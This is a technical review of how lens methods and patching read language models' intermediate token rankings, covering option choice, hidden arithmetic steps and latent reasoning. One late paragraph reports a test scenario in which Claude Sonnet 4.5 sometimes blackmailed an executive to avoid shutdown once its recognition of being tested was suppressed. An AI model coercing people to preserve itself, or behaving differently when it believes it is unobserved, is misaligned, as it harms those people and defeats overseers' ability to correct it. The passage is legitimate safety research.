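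### Four causes of a tie

Candidates are sometimes close because the text allows several continuations. After "She asked for a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and a good model should give each a substantial probability. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) calls this aleatoric uncertainty and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A researcher can test for aleatoric uncertainty by adding a detail that rules out one continuation, such as "She never drinks tea". If the text's ambiguity caused the tie, the gap between the candidates should widen. A detail that clarifies the question without giving away the answer should do little to separate the candidates when the model doesn't know the answer.

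*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also relies on clarification. It estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question rather than the variety of a model's answers, because answers can also vary when the model lacks knowledge. Text can be unclear even when there is no tie. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several right answers raised uncertainty scores even when the model answered correctly, but underspecified questions often had low scores because the model answered only one interpretation.

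Two close tokens can also be forms of the same word or different words for the same thing. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability although either may be a valid answer. One can test for this by adding up the probabilities of each word's forms, called grouped mass, and comparing the totals. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) does this for "yes" and "no" at every layer it covers, combining forms with and without a capital letter or a leading space. For Qwen models, it also adds the Chinese equivalents.

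A lens that fits the layer badly can create a tie or hide a difference. Researchers can check for this by applying another lens to the same vector, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to extract one kind of information. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) used both a probe and the logit lens to look for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The probe's accuracy levelled off at layer 20, but the emotion word's median rank in the lens readout stayed around 10,000 through layer 22 and then jumped to 2 or better at layer 23. From layer 20 to layer 22, the lens gave almost no sign of information that the probe could already extract. However, a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't prove that the lens is wrong about what the model is preparing to output.

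In the remaining case, the possible answers rank near the top of the list, but the model has not selected one. Researchers can test for this with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, save a vector, and substitute it for the corresponding vector while the model processes a second prompt. Suppose the two prompts offer the same options in a different order, so that the correct letter is B in the first and A in the second. If the saved vector changes the output from A to B, it already carries a selection. If the output stays A, the vector doesn't yet carry a selection that can persist through the later layers.

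| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The text allows several continuations | Add a detail that rules one out | The gap widens |
| Several tokens share one meaning | Add up the forms of each word | One word has a clear lead |
| The lens fits the layer badly | Read the same vector with another lens or a probe | The candidates separate |
| The model has gathered the options but not chosen | Patch in the vector from a prompt with a different right option | The answer does not change |

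A tie can have more than one cause. Grouping forms of the same word is a sensible first step because it takes no further runs of the model. Checking the last layer also helps identify the cause. A tie usually remains there if the text allows several continuations, but usually disappears if the lens was poor or later layers had yet to narrow the candidates.

### How answer options reach the top

The most direct evidence that models gather options before choosing one comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. The paper tested the same four models as in its experiments on parts of speech and facts, this time on four tasks with a fixed set of answers. The tasks were answering MMLU questions with options A to D, classifying SST texts as positive or negative, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Each prompt included four solved examples,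 and the paper used the tuned lens to track each option's average rank across the layers.

The other models and tasks followed a pattern similar to Pythia-6.9B's, with the valid options near the top well before their average order settled. Pythia-6.9B also showed some preference for A in its middle layers on MMLU. Other models had similar biases, which were extreme in GPT2-XL. The researchers call the two phases option collection and option reasoning. They place the transition at the earliest layer where valid options fill the top four places for MMLU or the top two for SST.

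Average ranks are good evidence for the first phase. The ranks of four different tokens add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 on any question, so if the average ranks of the four letters add up to 10, the letters fill the top four places on every question.

Close averages are much weaker evidence that the model is still choosing. Suppose a model has already settled every question, ranking each of A, B, C and D first on a quarter of them. The four averages can then be almost equal, as they would be if the model had chosen nothing, and small changes on a few questions could change which letter leads on average. To find out whether the model is still choosing, we would need to follow individual questions or group the options by whether the model finally chose them.

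The results also depend on the tuned lens, so the researchers checked it for a bias towards common tokens. On average, it gave those tokens about as much probability in early layers as the final layer did, while the logit lens gave them far too little. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tuned lens is trained to match the final layer. In a better check, they cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

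### Moving a vector from one task to another

The same researchers also ran a patching experiment that didn't use a lens. They gave a model an SST question and saved the vector at one layer, at the position where it generates the answer. While the model processed an MMLU question, they replaced its vector at the same layer and position with the saved one. They let the remaining layers run and recorded whether the answer was an MMLU letter, an SST label or something else.

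When the vector came from an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, but when it came from a layer after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative", even though the rest of the prompt was an MMLU question. An early replacement leaves enough layers for attention to bring in the letters from the unchanged part of the prompt, while a late one leaves too few.

This experiment measures only the model's actual output. A bad lens could make the transition appear at the wrong layer, but it could not make the model answer "positive" to an MMLU question.

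The average transition layer from the tuned lens closely matched where the output switched in the patching experiment for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2-7B, but it was too late for Llama 3-8B. In that model, "neutral" was among the top tokens on SST although it was not an option, and in one example two forms of "positive" ranked first and second at several layers. On MMLU, a lowercase letter was sometimes among the top four tokens. The definition of a transition layer counts only the exact option tokens, so it missed a transition that the patching experiment detected.

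The experiment shows when the vector determines which set of labels the answer comes from. It doesn't show that the choice within the set comes later, because the researchers counted any SST label, whether or not it matched the model's own answer to the SST question. The vector already contained the choice if the label usually matched that answer, but only the set of labels and perhaps a default if the label was "positive" regardless of the text.

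In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched vectors between prompts with different correct letters, a method that can detect the model's choice of letter. In one of their tasks, the prompt states an object's colour, and the model only has to pick the letter beside that colour. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching in vectors from before layer 24 did not change the answer. Patching in the vector from layer 24 did, and later layers did not undo the change.

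They then moved vectors from prompts labelled A to D into prompts labelled 1 to 4, keeping the right option in the same position. The key layer was now 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 its label. If so, this model chooses an option before its vector determines the set of labels, so we can't assume that the choice always comes after the switch in the SST experiment. Running both kinds of patching on the same model would show the order directly.

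Patching can also show around which layer a model makes a choice in tasks other than multiple-choice tests. *For What Reason?* (2026) studied how a Llama model distinguishes "so" from "yet" in sentences that end in "able" or "unable". Patching the last position changed the model's decision from around layer 15 onward.

### What a ranking of four letters hides

*The Hard Decision Layer* ranks only the four answer letters and examines when the model's final choice moves ahead of the other three. It averages the rank of the chosen option, whichever letter that is, which avoids the problem with averaging each letter separately. The hard decision layer is the one where this average improves most.

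The study tested four models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the results for QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Chosen option's mean rank, layer before | Mean rank at that layer | Mean accuracy from that layer on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.31 | 1.04 | .70 | .72 |
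| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.35 | 1.42 | .59 | .74 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.41 | 1.56 | .51 | .67 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.86 | 1.32 | .56 | .62 |

Finding a layer with the largest improvement is not evidence of a sudden decision, because every model has one, even if the choice emerges gradually. The size of the improvement is better evidence, and it is convincing for Qwen. Its final choice had a mean rank of 1.04 over 100 questions, so that choice was already first on at least 96. Llama's mean was 1.42, so another option was first on at least 14 questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama's mean was 1.97, so another option was first on at least 33. The paper suggests that Llama could still have competitive accuracy without the layers after this point, but those layers seem to help, given the rise from .59 to .74.

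The layer was fairly stable. It was the same on all four benchmarks for Qwen and Mistral, but on the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA it moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. In Qwen and Llama, it stayed the same with three or five options and with digits or Roman numerals as labels. Roman numerals made the change more gradual, with Qwen's accuracy averaging .57 from layer 25 on and ending at .77. The paper describes the layer as unaffected by fine-tuning, although fine-tuning moved Llama's from 23 back to 18 on SuperGPQA.

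Before the hard decision layer, accuracy was mostly close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The reason is unclear because the four letters were ranked only against each other, so they could have been anywhere in the full vocabulary ranking, such as places 1 to 4 or 10,001 to 10,004. If they were at the top, the model may have gathered the options without choosing one. If they were far down, their order may be little more than noise from the lens. The transition in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* can distinguish these cases because it uses the full ranking.

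A restricted ranking also leaves out tokens that the researcher did not expect. Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled some answer options Q, Z, R and X. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the question, and switched to the right labels only at layers 29 and 23 respectively. A ranking of just Q, Z, R and X would have hidden the switch. Their plots also include the highest score of any other token, which shows whether the answer letters have reached the top of the vocabulary.

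*The Hard Decision Layer* acknowledges that it ignores other forms of an answer, such as "b" or "second". It also includes a small test without fixed options, which examined the top ten tokens while Qwen solved math word problems. The top token again settled around layer 25, but the other nine showed no clear pattern.

### From a tie to indecision

Suppose two tokens have similar logit lens scores at a middle layer, and a researcher concludes that the model is undecided between them. We can test this conclusion if "undecided" means that nothing the model has computed by that layer determines which token will rank first in the final output. The conclusion then depends on several premises.

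The logit lens can lag behind the model, so it may show two tokens as tied after the model has already chosen between them. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching found the choice at layer 24, but the lens showed the largest rises for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29, so a tie at layer 25 could appear after the choice. For Olmo, it is reasonable to think that a lag of a few layers matters little when the tie is much earlier in the network. The lag may be longer in other models, so a patching test is safer than assuming it is short.

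The two tokens also have to be rival answers. They may instead be forms of the same word, or one may be an intermediate step towards the other, as "France" could be on the way to "Paris". Grouping deals with the word forms, but sometimes it isn't necessary. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that other forms can't change which of two answers leads if all other tokens together have less probability than the gap between the two. At layer 4 of the invented example, the other tokens have .12 and the gap is .72, so the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" is safe. At layer 3 they have .33 and the gap is .01, so other forms could change which answer leads. This shortcut therefore rarely helps with a close tie.

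A narrow gap between two candidates may come from neurons that rescale all the logits, rather than from a weak preference between the two words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that mainly change the length of the residual stream vector in directions to which the unembedding barely responds. The final normalisation then rescales everything else, which changes the entropy a lot but hardly affects the order of the tokens. Because rescaling changes every gap at a layer by the same factor, comparing the gap with others at that layer can show whether it is unusually narrow. Even an unusually narrow gap may be a settled result, however, if the text supports both words equally.

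Close candidates also don't show that the model is undecided if its choice already exists in another form or at another position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B while the models answered school science questions. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the position of the winning option from the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the probe still found the winning position but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, close to where the model outputs it. Two letters can therefore be tied at the last position even though the model has already picked an option.

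A readable signal may not control the answer. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the vector that their probes used, which had almost no effect at the line break but a large effect at the last token before the answer. This is evidence that the model had not yet fixed the letter at the line break. It is weaker evidence that the model had not chosen an option, because they patched only the directions used by the probes, and the model may store its choice in others.

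Finally, one token's small lead must not be enough to settle the outcome, though sometimes it is. At the last layer, any lead is enough under greedy decoding. Wiegreffe and colleagues examined Olmo 7B after 100,000 and 200,000 training steps and found that it already ranked the right letter first on most of the colour questions, although the letters' logits were close together. Further training mainly widened the gaps. To test whether a narrow lead matters at a middle layer, a researcher can count how often the token that leads there also wins at the end. If it nearly always does, the layer has settled the choice, even with a margin of 0.01.

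## Unspoken intermediate steps found below first place

In the invented Eiffel Tower example, "France" may be an unspoken step on the way to "Paris", but it never ranks first. Steps like this are the best reason to read a longer list, although finding "France" in second place doesn't show that the model used it to reach "Paris".

### Readable, represented and used

A token is readable if it ranks in the top k of a lens readout. One readout is enough to establish this, but the result depends on the lens and on k.

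An intermediate step is represented if the model's state carries information about that particular step. The evidence for this has to come from several prompts, because a token that ranks highly on every prompt carries no information about any of them. A researcher can compare how often the right token is a hit on its own prompt with how often it is a hit on other prompts of the same kind:

specificity = hit rate on the token's own prompts − hit rate on other prompts

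Suppose "France" is in the top five on 80 per cent of prompts about French landmarks. If it is also there on 78 per cent of prompts about Italian landmarks, its presence is almost no evidence of which country a prompt is about. If the second figure is 1 per cent, the state clearly distinguishes the two countries.

A represented step is used if it affects the answer. To test this, a researcher has to predict how changing the step inside the model will change the answer, then make the change. For example, replacing "France" with "Italy" should turn "Paris" into "Rome". If the answer turns into nonsense instead, the change may have damaged the computation.

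A model can represent a step without using it, for example if a later layer computes the answer another way. It can also use a step that doesn't appear in any list, because the unembedding responds to only some of the information in the residual stream.

### Related words counted as a set

An early measure used the whole list and did not look for any particular word. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, wanted to know how much a model has recalled about a subject by the time it has read the subject's name. For each subject s they collected a set A_s of tokens from Wikipedia passages about it, leaving out common words and word fragments. They then read the 50 most probable tokens at the last token of the name:

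attributes rate = (number of the top 50 tokens that are in A_s) / 50

If 20 of the 50 tokens are in the set, the rate is 0.4. With k = 1, the rate for a single subject could only be 0 or 1, so a state with only one related word, in first place, would get the same rate as a state with thirty related words on the list.

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the rate at the end of the name rose over the early and middle layers. This is good evidence that the state represents the subject in some detail, but not that the model uses any particular word on the list, since every related word counts equally toward the rate, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

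### Steps beneath a row of dots

Some models answer better when meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are placed between the question and the answer. The model can use the extra positions for computation, but readers can't tell from the text what it computes there.

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the missing steps in a model with four layers and 34 million parameters. Each input contained seven groups of three digits. The model had to decide whether any three groups added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Half of the training examples had written steps, and the rest had filler in their place.

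At the first two layers, the logit lens mostly ranked numbers from the input and the calculation first. The filler token, a dot, began to take first place at layer 3 and dominated at layer 4, the last layer, where a number from the calculation was often second. A top-2 readout of layer 4 therefore often shows a number where a top-1 readout shows only a dot. But a top-1 readout of the first two layers also shows numbers, so a researcher who reads every layer doesn't need the longer list to notice them.

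The second-place numbers are weak evidence of hidden reasoning. Half of the model's training examples wrote the steps out, so a number in second place may just be the token the model would write in that format. Bharadwaj also decoded whole sequences by choosing the highest-ranked token other than the filler and feeding each chosen token back into the model. Once the model has a number in its input, it may start reasoning in writing, so the recovered steps may not have existed in the original run. Bharadwaj tested this method by scoring the final true-or-false answers, not the steps, and did not intervene on the hidden states.

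*Reading Between the Dots*, from July 2026, provides much better evidence. It tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither specially trained with filler. In one task, the model adds a given number to a recalled fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died. In another, it adds two atomic numbers. In a third, it works through a list of equations with invented variable names, so it has to compute each step from the prompt. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent on the one-fact sums, from 21 to 24 per cent on the two-fact sums and from 31 to 61 per cent on the equations.

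To get a single list for each run, the researchers applied the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60 and subtracted each token's average probability over all examples at the same layer and position. This removes tokens that score highly regardless of the question. They then added the remaining scores across layers and positions and kept the top 50 tokens. The table gives the share of correctly answered examples in which the hidden value was among the first k number tokens on this list.

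| Hidden value | Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact in a one-fact sum | DeepSeek V3 | 63.4% | 84.8% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Both facts in a two-fact sum | DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 35.3% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Both facts in a two-fact sum | Kimi K2 | 0% | 73.7% | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| Middle variable in the equations | DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 82% | 95% | 97% |
| Product computed before that variable | DeepSeek V3 | 3% | 11% | 42% | 64% |

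The zeros follow from the scoring, because two different numbers can't both be first. The last two rows are more informative. In one example, the model has to go from 50 to 100 (the first product), 79 (the middle variable), 158 (the next product) and 129 (the final answer). When the middle variable was not first, the next product was first in 67 per cent of cases and the final answer in another 14 per cent. Because first place holds only one number, a longer list can show more steps of the same calculation.

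The advantage of the longer list comes partly from combining all layers and positions. In the comparison of lenses on DeepSeek V3 described earlier, the highest-ranked number was correct in 58 to 89 per cent of two-fact sums at the best location for each value. So a top-1 readout finds most of these values if the researcher knows where to look and ignores every token that isn't a number. A researcher who has a single combined list and doesn't know where the steps are needs the lower-ranked tokens more.

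The model represents these values, and they can be read from the lists. When the researchers scored each example against another example's list, the hit rate for the middle variable at k = 5 fell from 94.8 to 1.3 per cent. A general tendency to list plausible numbers can't explain a drop that large.

The study also gave the 50-token list to a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which numbers the first model had been thinking about. The judge's first two guesses included both facts in 82.3 per cent of DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, compared with 35.2 per cent for the first two numbers on the list. The researchers conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already on the list, which explains most of its success. But when they replaced both facts on the list with random numbers, the judge still named the right pair 39.2 per cent of the time. It probably worked out some atomic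 numbers from element names that were on the list and in the original question. The hit rates in the table are therefore a safer measure of what the hidden states contain.

A value can rank higher without the model representing it more strongly. With ten dots, both facts were in the top two in 34.0 per cent of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 55.4 per cent of its wrong ones. The sum was in the top two in 21.7 per cent of correct answers and 2.0 per cent of wrong ones. When the model failed to add the two numbers, the sum dropped out of the top places, so the two facts moved up. This suggests that many errors come from the addition and not from recalling the facts.

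To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers copied vectors that the model stores for each position, and that attention reads at later positions, from one run to another. They used 500 pairs of one-fact sums with the same given number but different facts. In each pair, they replaced the vectors stored at the filler positions in one run with those from the other, the donor. With 100 dots, the rank of the donor's answer improved from 96 to 11, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. On the equations, the rank improved from 236 to 15. The model's answer changed in 34.7 per cent of cases, but it became the donor's answer in only 6.4 per cent.

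Anyone who recorded only the model's top answer would miss an improvement from rank 96 to 11, so rank is as useful for measuring an intervention as for reading a layer. The low share of complete switches probably means that the model also uses the question itself, which still points to the original answer.

A transplant moves everything stored at the chosen positions, including information that the lens doesn't show. The researchers tested which positions mattered by using two-fact sums that differed only in the first fact. Prompts with 50 dots had 53 filler positions, counting the surrounding label. Transplanting all 53 improved the donor answer's rank by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens often showed the first fact improved it by 65 places, and transplanting the other 41 improved it by 12. The lens therefore finds the positions that matter most, but this doesn't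 prove that the model reads the fact from the same directions as the lens.

### Models that reason in vectors

CODI trains a model to replace written reasoning with a short series of vectors. The model learns to solve problems with written steps. It also learns to reach the same internal state by feeding a fixed number of vectors back to itself without turning them into words. These vectors leave no text to read, so a lens readout could be especially useful.

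In a short research sprint, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B this way with six vectors. They published the results in December 2025 as *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. With k = 1, the logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. The two intermediate values also had high probability at these positions across 1,000 similar problems, even when the final answer was wrong.

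A top-1 readout was therefore enough to find both steps. Most of the remaining tokens had very low probability and made little sense, so a longer list would have added little.

Cywinski and colleagues showed that the model uses these values by replacing vectors. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the third or fifth vector with an average over other problems with the same intermediate value, but fell when the average was over problems with different values. When they replaced the fifth vector with one for a chosen value, the model gave the answer implied by that value much more often than it did with a random vector, although most answers did not switch.

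They also removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the prompt. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and supplying the original vectors raised it to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the intact prompt. Vectors from other problems worked equally well if they had the same intermediate values, but did not help if the values were different. The vectors seem to contribute little besides these values.

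However, the model often does not need the vectors. Cywinski and colleagues trained one model to answer directly, after written steps, or after the six vectors.

| Test | Direct answer | After six vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 45.8% | 48.5% |

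The vectors made no difference on everyday knowledge and only a modest difference on two of the three mathematics tests. Even on MultiArith, the model's accuracy without them was about four fifths of its accuracy with them. Replacing the last two vectors with random ones didn't lower accuracy on the researchers' own problems. An intermediate value in one of these vectors may therefore be readable, and may even affect the answer, on a problem the model could solve without it.

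Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether CODI keeps to this pattern on longer calculations. They trained a three-layer model on chains in which each state depends on the previous one:

s_t = s_(t−1) x_t + 1 (mod 50)

Here mod 50 means the remainder after division by 50. On chains with two updates, the average probability of the intermediate state ranged from .36 to .71 across the six vectors. Liang and Pan used these probabilities and not a cut-off k, but we can calculate a minimum for the top-1 readout. Any state with a probability above .5 must rank first. If a share f of the readouts are above .5, the average can't exceed f + .5(1 − f), so an average of .71 means that f is at least .42. A top-1 readout would therefore have found the state in at least 42 per cent of cases at the position with the highest average. At the position with the lowest,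 the state could have averaged .36 without ever ranking first.

On chains with two or three updates, all the intermediate states were readable. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were. Small trained classifiers could not reliably find the earlier states either, so the logit lens's limitations don't fully explain why those states were unreadable. The model seems to shorten the calculation instead of going through every step.

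The arithmetic may explain this. If the current state is 5 or 10 and the next input is 10, the product is 50 or 100, and both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 50. The next state is 1 either way, so the model no longer needs to know the previous state. If a prime number replaces 50, multiplying by anything other than zero never merges two states. Liang and Pan found that using a prime number lowered accuracy and weakened or removed the readable steps. Depending on the task, the absence of an early step can therefore mean that the model found a shortcut or that it failed.

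Liang and Pan's interventions also show that an intermediate value can be readable at a position without the model depending on that position. They changed the second input of a two-update chain, then restored the original state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker just before the six vectors brought accuracy back to 100 per cent at the best layer. Restoring it at the first vector brought back about 80 per cent, and at the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring it at any of the last four had no effect, even though the intermediate state was readable at all six. One possible reason is that earlier vectors still supplied the wrong value. When they let the answer read from only one position, any of the first four vectors was enough for most of the accuracy.

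*Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ranks of intermediate and final results on arithmetic problems in Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before answering. The study found only limited signs of step-by-step reasoning, and the rank curves depended heavily on the layer within the block and on which of two decoders the researchers used. A rank curve follows a token however low it ranks, so a short top-k list can't explain this result. The model may have no separate intermediate steps, or it may hold them in a form that neither decoder can read.

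Unlike Huginn, CODI learns from written solutions while it learns to use vectors, which probably encourages it to represent steps as ordinary number tokens. Cywinski and colleagues warn that a model trained without written reasoning may develop representations that the logit lens can't read.

### Unspoken words in Claude models

The intermediate steps so far are mostly numbers that the researchers knew in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, uses ranked lists from the Jacobian lens to look for a wider range of unspoken words in the company's Claude models.

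In one example, the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model simply counted to five. As it counted, the lists contained "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" were near the top. A top-1 readout would have shown only some of these words at each layer. The readout doesn't establish that the model was introspecting, because the word "introspect" in the prompt could bring up related vocabulary whether or not the model examined its own state.

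In a better-controlled experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first at a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared lower on the list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" ranked first and then "seven" did. Without the instruction, such words almost never appeared. For arithmetic and for categories such as fruits, they counted a success only if the target reached first place at some layer and position, so these findings don't depend on a longer list. However, a top-1 rule is easier to satisfy across many layers and positions than at a single one.

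In other examples, the lower-ranked tokens add information. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared together with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The extra numbers suggest that the model had an approximate count, which "forty" alone would not show.

A readout's meaning also depends on its depth. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The lists are noisy until about layer 38, where they begin to favour a few words strongly and the top word starts to persist from one position to the next. After about layer 92, the lists switch to the next token of the text. While the model was copying the word "crookedly", for example, "edly" replaced the fruit words, so a top-1 readout of only the last layers would miss the unspoken task.

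To compare lenses, Gurnee and colleagues used six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word. They counted the word as found at k if it was in the top k at any layer. Each lens's score was the area under the curve of hit rate against k, over a range of k on a logarithmic scale. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100, so the score weights the first few places heavily. It equals 1 if the word always reaches first place.

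The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead was small for questions that require two facts and for word associations, and larger for arithmetic, rhymes, spelling errors and prompts in several languages. In one two-fact question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed only fragments before layer 58.

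The tuned lens scored lowest, but its lists sometimes contained intermediate words. At some layers, "Mars" and "nine" ranked below the predicted output, so a top-1 readout would have missed them.

A word on one of these lists doesn't necessarily stand for a separate thought. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words, and Gurnee and colleagues counted a word as present if it was in the top 25 at any layer between the noisy early layers and the last few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read were present at a time. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The state represents the category, so finding "shark" in the top 25 doesn't show that the model remembers reading "shark".

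### Swapping and removing unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses an intermediate word by swapping it for another. Each token has a vector v at each layer, the direction against which the Jacobian lens measures the residual stream. For a source word s and a target word t, they found the amounts c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the residual stream vector h. They then exchanged the two amounts:

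h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", after the swap it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same, so the swap is a more specific test than a transplant, which moves the entire stored state.

When the prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, the swap put the predicted new answer first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

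The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap could change the answer without affecting any intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate word worked at layers about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer. If swapping the intermediate word had worked only because its direction contained some of the answer's, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

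The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate word without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that implied the word in different ways. They split this vector into a combination of up to 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values. In these questions, most of the effect on the answer came through the small part of the state that the lens can read.

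The swaps worked less well in another set of tests, which replaced the country, month, animal or number that a question was about. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swaps were twice as strong. Swaps worked particularly badly for numbers, whose lens directions were only weakly present before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

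In a different intervention, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for tokens among the model's ten most probable outputs. With the widest band, accuracy on two-fact questions fell almost to zero, while performance on tasks such as classifying a text as positive or negative was essentially unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. These results show that the top ten words matter as a group, but they can't show that the words in places 2 to 10 matter individually, because the intervention also removed the first word.

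Researchers have also used words from top-k lists to change a model's behaviour. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues collected words such as "fake" and "fictional" that appeared in the top 20, some of which a top-1 readout might have missed. When they removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused in the other 167 runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

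Independent work on open models has mostly checked the readings rather than the swaps. The DeepSeek V3 comparison and the informal GPT-2 test described earlier did not find the Jacobian lens better than the logit lens. *Reading Between the Dots* adds that the DeepSeek lens raised the scores of all number tokens together through the first two thirds of the network. This would make any number more likely to enter a top-k list, but it wouldn't change how numbers rank against each other. The DeepSeek comparison isn't an exact replication. Its lens measured effects on the last layer, while Gurnee and colleagues usually stopped one layer earlier for Sonnet 4.5 because the last layer sometimes added noise.

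An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why a ranked list can't replace an intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was often among the top three words whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, and made it name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when it was asked for a famous author. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model therefore used this representation of "Spanish" in only some of the tasks, although the word was equally readable in all of them.

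The other experiment showed the opposite. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right point, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet number words were almost never in the top three, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When Claude was asked for the line length directly, the numbers appeared on the lists, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

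## False positives in long lists and the choice of k

Researchers looking for words that a model doesn't output search many layers and positions, often reading the top 10 to 50 tokens at each. A longer list can reveal an intermediate step, but it is also more likely to include unrelated words.

### How many hits to expect by chance

Suppose a lens ranked the vocabulary completely at random. A given token would then appear in a top-k list with probability k/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. If a researcher searches n lists for any of m acceptable words, the average number of accidental hits is:

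expected chance hits = m k n / V

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and 50,257 tokens, so reading it at six positions produces 288 lists.

| k | One target word | Any of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .006 | .11 |
| 10 | .057 | 1.15 |
| 50 | .29 | 5.7 |
| 100 | .57 | 11.5 |

With k = 10, a single target word would rarely appear by chance. But a researcher who accepts any of 20 words would average more than one hit per prompt, even though this lens extracts no information from the model. If the lists were independent, 68 per cent of prompts would have at least one hit.

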